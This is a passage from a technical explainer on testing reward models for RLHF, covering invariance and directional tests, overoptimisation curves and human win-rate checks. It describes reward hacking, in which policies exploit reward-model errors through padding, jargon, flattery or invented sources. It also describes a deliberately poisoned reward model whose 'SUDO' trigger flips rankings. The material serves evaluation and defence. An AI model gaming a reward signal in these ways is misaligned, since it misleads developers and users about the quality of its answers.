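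| Change | Correct response | Type of test |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase both answers | The ranking stays the same | Invariance |
| Add a space before each punctuation mark in both answers | The ranking stays the same | Invariance |
| Insert a factual error into one answer | That answer's score falls | Directional |
| Replace an answer with one to a different question | The score falls | Directional |
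| Make an answer longer without adding information | Whatever people prefer | Needs human judgement |

Changing only one property of an answer is hard. A language model that lengthens an answer also introduces its own typical phrasing, and the reward model may respond to that instead of the length. To address this, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had GPT-4o lengthen an answer and then shorten the longer version, and they compared the two rewrites. Both contain GPT-4o's typical phrasing, so its effect on the comparison largely cancels out.

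Simple counts can confirm that the rewriting worked. For instance, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters and counts paragraph breaks.

The developer should record the size of each effect as well as its direction. If padding raises the average score by 0.4 and a factual error lowers it by 0.3, a padded wrong answer will usually score higher than a concise correct one, even though the model passes the test for factual errors. If a test changes the prompt, the raw scores before and after are not comparable, because the constant C(x) may differ between the two prompts. The developer can still check whether the ranking of the two answers changes.

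### Changes that should not matter

The largest set of invariance tests is *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), which altered the pairs in RewardBench in 28 ways and tested ten leading reward models from December 2024, along with GPT-4o. The table gives results for one of the ten, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. The starting accuracy varies because some changes apply only to certain kinds of question.

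| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 91.6% | 90.9% |
| Paraphrase | 90.5% | 75.0% |
| Letters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets | 90.5% | 58.8% |
| Formats of correct and wrong maths answers swapped | 95.3% | 72.7% |
| Correct code labelled "bad", wrong code labelled "good" | 92.7% | 22.0% |

In RewardBench's maths questions, every correct answer puts its final result in a box, and every wrong one puts it under the heading "Answer". Always choosing the boxed answer would therefore get every maths question right. After Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, the model's accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points.

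The code result comes from adding a comment to the end of each line, which doesn't change what the program does. When both programs had the comment "bad" on every line, the model's accuracy didn't change. The model seems to have scored the code as if the comments were judgments of its quality.

Accuracy alone can also hide instability in these tests. The accuracy of another model, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, rose from 70.6% to 83.5% when the researchers added meaningless phrases such as "and true is true" to the prompts and answers. At least 12.9% of its rankings must have changed, but a table of accuracy losses would not show this. As in a seed test, the developer should count rankings that change from wrong to right as well as those that change from right to wrong.

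Some of the loss from paraphrasing may be legitimate, because some paraphrases may have changed the meaning. A language model wrote them, and the researchers checked only a small sample by hand.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports a search for rewordings that flip a reward model's rankings, rather than a test of a fixed list of changes. The researchers took pairs that a reward model had ranked correctly and found the words that most influenced its scores. They had GPT-4o rephrase the text at those points without changing its meaning, and repeated this until the ranking flipped, up to 15 times. On a dataset about harmlessness, this flipped 41% of the correct rankings by Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the strongest open reward models.

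The researchers also added a sentence to each answer. The better one got a warning, such as "This response may be harmful or misleading", and the worse one got an endorsement. Trying five such pairs of sentences flipped 36% of the correct rankings.

These figures show how many rankings a deliberate search can flip, which is more than ordinary rewording would flip. The search also started only from correct rankings, so it could only lower accuracy. The model had ranked just 61.9% of the pairs correctly, and it probably got some of those right by narrow margins. In the second test, a reader could reasonably rate an answer lower for containing a warning against itself, so not every flip is clearly a mistake.

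To find out what changes inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates a model's internal state into thousands of separate features, few of which are active at once. A simple classifier using these features distinguished successful paraphrase attacks from ordinary pairs with 94.6% accuracy, compared with 50.9% when it used the internal state directly. The feature-based classifier's accuracy fell to 72.5% when a different language model wrote the paraphrases. The researchers' best correction method restored 81% of the rankings that added sentences had flipped, but only about 20% of those that paraphrases had flipped.

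### Why invariance is not enough

A reward model can pass invariance tests even if its scores don't depend on quality at all. If it scores answers only by word count, it will keep its ranking under any paraphrase that preserves length. If it gives every answer the same score, no change to an answer will affect that score.

Invariance is therefore another form of consistency. An invariance test changes the wording of the input instead of the model's training seed.

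Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a perfectly robust model of low quality would be useless, and their own results include a mild example of robustness improving while accuracy fell. They trained a reward model with an extra penalty on the squared difference between its scores for an answer and for a paraphrase of that answer. On safety questions, the average loss of accuracy from the 28 changes fell from 9.2 points to 5.8, but accuracy also fell, from 84.6% to 78.9% on the original questions and from 75.3% to 73.1% on the altered ones.

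The same training worked better on difficult chat questions, where accuracy on the altered pairs rose from 54.1% to 57.7%. Language model judges tended to prefer the answers that the steadier model picked in best-of-64. Greater invariance can therefore accompany better judgement, but a developer has to measure the two separately.

### Changes that should matter

Directional tests catch a model that ignores content. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early one, Contrast Instructions, which uses pairs of prompts that are worded alike but need different answers. One prompt asks for the primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow), and its partner asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue). For each prompt, the reward model should score that prompt's answer above the partner's. A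 model that ignores the prompt prefers the same answer both times, so it is right half the time.

Reward models built on LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, were right 53.6% of the time on average across four datasets. A majority vote of three of the researchers on 100 examples was right 82.8% of the time. One likely reason the models did poorly is that ordinary training pairs contain two answers to the same prompt, so a model can often rank them by general quality without learning whether an answer fits its question.

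Shen and colleagues also reversed the test by fixing the answer and comparing its scores under two prompts. The correct prompt gave the higher score 49.4% of the time. This result is harder to interpret because C(x) can differ between the two prompts, so even a model that always ranks answers correctly could fail.

Maths problems allow a clearer test because each answer is either right or wrong. *One Bias After Another* took a correct and an incorrect answer of similar length to each problem, then used a language model to make the correct one more verbose. The verbose answers averaged 477 words, compared with 171 for the concise ones. A good reward model should prefer the correct answer equally often whether it is concise or verbose.

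An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct answers were concise but usually chose correctly when they were verbose, so its apparent skill at maths came from a preference for longer answers. Several newer models had the opposite bias and chose the correct answer less often when it was verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. A test that checked only for that preference would have missed the new bias.

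The researchers also tested hedging by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the answer. A hesitant correct answer should still score higher than a confident wrong one, but hedging the correct answer lowered the five models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

### When people have to judge the change

People may like a list in one answer and find it annoying in another, so it is often unclear how a reward model should respond to a change in style. To find out what people prefer, Bharadwaj and colleagues varied five properties of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each property, they had three people judge each of 100 pairs, then compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models.

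The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. The models preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, and people in 20.9%. If the models' choices about jargon had been unrelated to people's, the two would have conflicted on about 49% of pairs. They conflicted on more than 50%, so the models' choices on these pairs did not predict what people wanted.

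Lists gave a different result. The models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, but people chose it at a similar rate, and the models and people disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. A developer who assumed that formatting shouldn't matter would have wrongly reported this preference as a serious fault.

Similar overall rates can also hide disagreement on individual pairs. The reward models chose the more flattering answer about as often as people did, but not always on the same pairs, so they disagreed with the majority 40.6% of the time. Some of this disagreement arose because the raters were themselves divided. On average, they agreed with the majority on flattery about 74% of the time.

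All four reward models had trained on the same preference data, so the researchers looked there for the cause. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. But in the controlled test, people chose the version with more jargon only 20.9% of the time. One explanation is that jargon often accompanies real expertise in ordinary answers, and people like the expertise, but the models learned to reward the jargon itself.

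Across all five properties, the presence of the changed feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

To reduce these biases, the researchers added training pairs in which the worse answer had padding, jargon or another of the five properties. The models' rate of preferring jargon fell by 25.8 points, almost to the human rate, and their rate of disagreement with people over vagueness fell by 22.8 points. Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have missed a large change in what the models reward.

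The evidence has limits. About 90 pairs per property remained after the researchers removed ties, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points. The 26-point gap for length is well outside that margin, but some smaller gaps are not. All the questions were in English and had no earlier conversation. The researchers themselves judged the vagueness pairs because judging them required technical knowledge.

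### Properties nobody thought to vary

These tests can find a fault only if someone varies the property that triggers it. An extreme example in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* is a reward model that other researchers had deliberately trained on data with 10% poisoned examples. Putting the word "SUDO" near the end of the prompt flipped 92.5% of its correct rankings on the harmlessness dataset. Without that word, it was the most accurate of the study's four models, at 73.9%. Tests of length, jargon and paraphrase would not have revealed the trigger, nor would held-out pairs without the word.

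Accidental faults can be just as hard to guess. Few developers would have thought to check, as Christian and colleagues did, whether a reward model prefers "freedom" to "love". There are also many known faults to check for. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers twelve kinds of bias and reports that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B is still highly susceptible to several.

Passing a test also means less once a developer has trained the model on similar examples. A model trained to resist padding and jargon may pass tests for both and still have an untested bias. However, training on one kind of change can also make the model more resistant to others. On difficult chat questions, training on paraphrases alone roughly halved the accuracy lost to the other changes in *reWordBench*, from 17.1 points to 8.9. A developer can check for this effect by keeping some kinds of change out of training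 and using them only for testing.

Newer methods try to find biases that nobody has listed. *BiasScope* (2026) first uses known biases to provoke mistakes in language models used as judges. A second language model then suggests new biases that might explain the mistakes, and the method tests each suggestion by making a controlled change to the answers.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) applies a similar idea to reward models. It samples 50 pairs, suggests reasons for the model's choices, and tests each reason by changing the answers in both directions. A reason counts as a possible bias only if it passes this test and the model's choice conflicts with human preference.

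This approach widens the search, but it misses any bias the raters share, because the model's choice then agrees with theirs. It can also miss rare faults. A fault that affects 1% of pairs has about a 60% chance of not appearing in a sample of 50.

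## Testing the reward model under optimisation

A fault that affects a reward model's scores for one answer in a hundred barely changes its accuracy on held-out pairs. But if the fault inflates those scores, the affected answers can make up most of what users see when a system keeps only the highest-scoring answers.

### How selection finds overrated answers

Suppose 99% of a policy's answers have true quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model's scores match it exactly. The other 1% are worthless, with a quality of 0, but the reward model scores them at 2, perhaps because they cite invented sources in a confident tone. On random pairs of answers, the reward model picks the better one 98% of the time.

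In best-of-n, an overrated answer wins whenever the n answers include at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^n. Otherwise, the winner is the best of n ordinary answers, and its average quality is n/(n + 1).

| n | An overrated answer wins | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 47% | 1.47 | 0.52 |
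| 256 | 92% | 1.92 | 0.08 |

True quality peaks at 0.82 when n is about 10 and then falls sharply, while the reward model's score keeps rising. A developer who watched only the score would choose n = 256.

The opposite fault does almost no harm. Suppose the 1% were excellent answers, with a quality of 1, and the model scored them below everything else. Accuracy would again be 98%, but best-of-256 would still give an average quality of about 0.996, because there are plenty of other good answers. Both faults lower accuracy by the same amount, so accuracy can't show which one a model has.

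A reward model that performs well under best-of-n may still fail in reinforcement learning. If the policy writes a kind of answer that the reward model overrates once in a million attempts, best-of-256 will almost never select one. But a training run that samples millions of answers will probably include a few, and each one's high score makes the policy more likely to write similar answers.

### Overoptimisation curves

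Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality rises and falls as optimisation gets stronger. They used the gold-model design that Coste and colleagues later borrowed. InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model was the gold standard and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and scored the policy's answers with the gold model.

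Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. The gold score, measured from its starting value, closely followed these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, it peaks at 1 when d = 2 (n ≈ 147) and falls to 0.75 by d = 3 (n ≈ 22,000).

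Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

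They also explain why the gold score falls instead of just levelling off. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Then the expected gain in quality is a fixed share of the gain in score:

gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores two points higher is one point better on average. Selecting for higher scores therefore still raises average quality, but only by half as much as the score. Average quality can fall only if there is some other kind of error, such as the rare large errors in the example above. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in their experiments to answers that had moved outside the reward model's training data, where features such as length no longer indicated quality.

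The main limitation, as in the study by Coste and colleagues, is that the gold standard was itself a model. The curves therefore show how far a policy can exploit differences between two reward models, but do not measure the gold model's own errors about people's preferences.

A follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as the standard, so a model again took the place of human judges.

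### Training a new policy on a finished reward model

In some projects the reward model and the policy learn together. The policy acts, a person compares samples of its behaviour, the reward model learns from the comparisons, and the policy trains on the updated reward. If the policy ends up behaving well, this shows that the sequence of rewards guided it well, but the final reward model alone may fail to train another policy.

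McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by freezing the finished reward model and training a new policy on it from scratch. One task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. The labels came from the task's true reward. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and then five new policies on each.

They varied how long the first policy trained between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, and kept the number of comparisons the same. With more training, the first policy performed better but the new policies performed worse. This is probably because a well-trained policy produces mostly good running, so the comparisons contain little about how to get from stumbling to running. A new policy starts out stumbling, and the reward model has learned little about that stage.

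A second experiment used a small grid with two rooms, where the policy earned reward for staying in the inner one. With a single reward model, some new policies did much better than the first policy, but almost as many did much worse, with almost no reward. With the average of five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the first.

The first policy had rarely visited the outer room, so each reward model extrapolated the rewards there, and some of its predictions were higher than any reward in the inner room. These overestimates differed between models, so averaging the predictions reduced them. The models had also trained on different resamples of the data. Neither task involved a language model.

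These results matter to a developer who wants to use an existing reward model for a new policy. The reward model's success with the old policy is weak evidence that it will work with the new one, because the new policy will write different answers.

### Cheap tests and the quality of the trained policy

Training a policy and having people judge it is slow and expensive, so developers usually choose reward models by their benchmark scores. Frick and colleagues tested which scores predict people's judgements of the trained policy. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, combines the Chatbot Arena votes described earlier with questions whose answers a program can check, such as maths and coding problems. Each of these questions comes with 32 answers.

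The researchers selected nine well-known reward models and used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the answer that a reward model scored highest was labelled "chosen", and another, from a randomly drawn rank, was labelled "rejected". The researchers then trained a separate copy of the Llama model on each reward model's pairs, using direct preference optimisation. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting policies, without knowing which was which.

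The best policy scored 1216 on the site's rating scale, against 1178 for the untrained Llama model, so it would win about 55% of direct comparisons with that model. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the untrained model, by margins small enough to be chance. One of these four was trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest of the nine reward models.

A reward model's accuracy on individual human comparisons predicted these ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to about 0.80 when the researchers judged each reward model by its weakest categories, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak area. How well a reward model ranked 20 chatbots overall was almost uncorrelated with the ratings, and scores on the first RewardBench were negatively correlated with them.

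With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures, so the correlation for the best one is probably overestimated.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *REWARDBENCH 2*, ran a larger test without human votes. On most questions in their benchmark, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. They also used 113 reward models to select the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks covering maths, coding, factual knowledge and following instructions. Scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers.

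The benchmark was less useful for reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a policy with each of 17 reward models, starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Poor reward models produced poor policies, but reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that scored near 60.

Some reward models with high benchmark scores produced much worse policies when the reward model and the policy came from different versions of a language model, even if both versions descended from Llama 3.1 8B. The same happened when the reward model had trained on different kinds of prompts from the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

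Their results may understate overoptimisation, because they report each policy's best checkpoint. If a policy improved and then deteriorated, only the improvement would count.

A test that takes little compute seems to work better when it resembles the planned use. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared a test on ordinary pairs of answers with a stricter one, in which a reward model passes only if it scores the best answer above every alternative in a list. The stricter test generally predicted more accurately how well reward models selected the best of five answers. GPT-4 supplied the labels, and the study included no reinforcement learning.

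Similarly, *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that language model judges did worse at picking a correct result from a group with four to seven flawed ones than at comparing it with one flawed result at a time. Some of this drop is expected because each additional flawed result gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. A judge that gets each comparison right 90% of the time, independently, will rank the correct result above all of four flawed ones only 66% of the time.

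### When a more accurate reward model trains more slowly

Reinforcement learning depends on the size of score differences as well as their direction. Suppose a reward model scores a good answer 0.501 and a bad one 0.500. Best-of-n will pick the good answer, but reinforcement learning will hardly make that answer more likely, because its reward is barely above average.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a general version of this. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own answers to a prompt. When this variance is low, the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

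(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower limit on the training time is ten times higher. The result holds no matter how accurate the reward model is.

The researchers put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them, because multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold. On this scale, a reward model has low variance if it gives similar scores to the answers the policy is likely to write and very different scores only to answers the policy rarely writes. A reward model can therefore suit one policy but not another.

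In their main experiment, they used an open reward model called ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models, including a version of ArmoRM with compressed score differences but the same rankings.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
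| Trained half on the policy's answers | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

The perfectly accurate compressed model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones did. Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the training prompts correlated with reward variance at 0.83 and with accuracy on other models' answers at −0.51. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

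The negative correlation is largely due to the compressed model, which the researchers built to make the point, and they note that accuracy is not always a bad sign. The finding is also about how fast the policy improves. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models than under ArmoRM itself, and could fall. High variance helps a policy change quickly, but whether those changes increase the true reward still depends on accuracy.

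### Good correlation, poor choices

Another quick test is to measure the correlation between a model's scores and human ratings over a whole dataset. Suppose two answers to an easy question have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.8, and two answers to a hard question have 0.3 and 0.2. A model scores them 0.8, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3. The overall correlation is 0.95, but the model picks the worse answer to each question. It has learned which question is easier, but that doesn't help it choose between answers to the same question.

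Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found this pattern with GPT-5 as the judge. It scored four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. The scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings, but only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. To show what this means for best-of-n, Landesberg used a measure called recovery:

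recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best answer − quality of a random choice)

Choosing answers by the judge's scores recovered 21% of the gain that perfect choices would have produced. Including some deliberately bad answers raised recovery to 67% and the overall correlation to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart.

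GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the comparisons were ties. When Landesberg asked it to compare two answers directly, recovery on pairs rose from 21% to 61%. A trained reward model gives finer scores and would rarely produce ties, so these figures may not apply to it. But the difference between prompts is an even bigger problem for a reward model, because of the constant C(x). A developer should calculate correlations within each prompt, and measure recovery on answers as similar as those the model will choose between.

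### Where the findings conflict

Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy predicts a good policy, Razin and colleagues found that it can be misleading, and Malik and colleagues found that it stops mattering above a modest level. Much of the disagreement comes from how each study used the reward model. Frick and colleagues used reward models only to rank answers when creating training pairs, so the size of the score differences had no effect. Best-of-n also uses only the ranking, and Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. The size of the differences affected training only in the reinforcement learning experiments.

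The studies also measured success differently. Razin and colleagues used early progress towards a model's scores, Malik and colleagues used the best checkpoint's benchmark results, and Frick and colleagues used human votes.

These explanations don't resolve everything. Three of the reward models that people indirectly judged on Chatbot Arena also appear among the leading models on RewardBench 2:

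| Reward model | Score on RewardBench 2 | Human rating of the policy it trained |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 75.8 | 1173 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 1176 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 66.5 | 1189 |

The two orders are exactly opposite. A nine-point lead on the benchmark therefore doesn't guarantee that people will prefer the resulting policy, though three models with overlapping error margins can't show that the benchmark is misleading in general. Razin and colleagues treated ArmoRM as the true reward, but the policy trained with it came only fifth out of nine with human voters.

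The role of the base model is also unclear. Malik and colleagues found that even a small mismatch between reward model and policy seriously harmred reinforcement learning. But InternLM2-7B-Reward, which comes from a different model family from Llama, produced the third-best Llama policy in the human vote. That policy learned from pairs of its own answers, which may make a mismatch less harmful, but neither study tested this directly.

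### Asking people to compare the outputs

The strongest check is to optimise a policy as planned and ask people whether its answers have improved. The developer should repeat this at several optimisation strengths, because one test can't show whether quality is still rising or has begun to fall.

For best-of-n, the optimisation strengths could be n = 4, 16, 64 and 256. The developer can generate 256 answers to each prompt once and use the first 4, 16 and 64 for the smaller tests. For reinforcement learning, the developer can test checkpoints saved at regular intervals, including some from well after the planned stopping point. The prompts should be new to both the reward model and the policy.

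For each prompt, raters see one answer from the optimised policy and one from the starting policy, in random order and without labels. The optimised policy's human win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, with a tie counted as half a win.

To put the reward on the same scale, the developer can calculate the win rate that the reward model predicts:

predicted win rate = average of sigmoid(r(optimised answer) − r(starting answer))

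The constant C(x) cancels because both answers share a prompt. Suppose raters judge 400 prompts at each strength, with these results:

| n | Predicted win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68% | 62% |
| 16 | 80% | 66% |
| 64 | 87% | 63% |
| 256 | 92% | 55% |

The human win rate has a margin of error of about 5 points, so these data can't show whether n = 16 or n = 64 is better. The fall from 66% to 55% is clear, so the developer should not use n = 256, even though it gives the highest reward. To choose between 16 and 64, raters can compare the two sets of answers directly. They can skip about a quarter of the prompts, where the highest-reward answer of the 64 is also the highest-reward answer of the 16.

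Repeating the test with a policy trained against a reward model from a different seed shows whether the turning point depends on the seed. If both policies start to get worse at the same optimisation strength and for the same reason, such as padding, the two reward models probably share an error.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic made this comparison with a 52-billion-parameter policy. Crowdworkers compared versions of the policy saved during training, including the first. Their ratings showed that the policy improved significantly, but did not match the reward model's predictions. The researchers attribute much of the mismatch to the change in the policy's answers.

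The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of new comparisons between answers from the earliest models, 70% of those between answers chosen by best-of-n selection, and 67% of those between answers from policies trained with reinforcement learning. Some decline is expected, because better answers are harder to tell apart.

Bai and colleagues responded by collecting comparisons of the optimised policy's answers and retraining the reward model about once a week. To check whether this helped, they trained two reward models on datasets of equal size, only one of which included the newer comparisons. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the newer data. A retrained reward model needs a new human test, because the policy optimised against it may exploit different errors.

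A confident tone, for example, can also fool human raters, and the human win rate will then rise without any improvement in the answers. For factual questions, the developer should therefore have experts check some of the answers and give them enough time to look things up.

### A second reward model as judge

A cheaper check uses a second reward model instead of the raters. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimised policies against the first model and scored the answers with both. The two scores stayed close until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model's score rose above the second's. Larger reward models were more robust to this optimisation than smaller ones.

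A gap like this shows that the policy has exploited errors specific to the first model. The absence of a gap proves much less, because both models started from the same kind of pretrained model and learned from the same pool of crowdworkers, who followed the same instructions. Bai and colleagues call these experiments inconclusive because the two models may fail in the same way.

Two such models are likely to share some errors but not others. In the last table, a second model might predict a win rate of 84% for best-of-256, below the first model's 92% but still far above the 55% that people gave it.

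A developer can run the second model at every checkpoint with little extra compute and stop training when the scores diverge. If the scores stay close, people still have to compare the answers.
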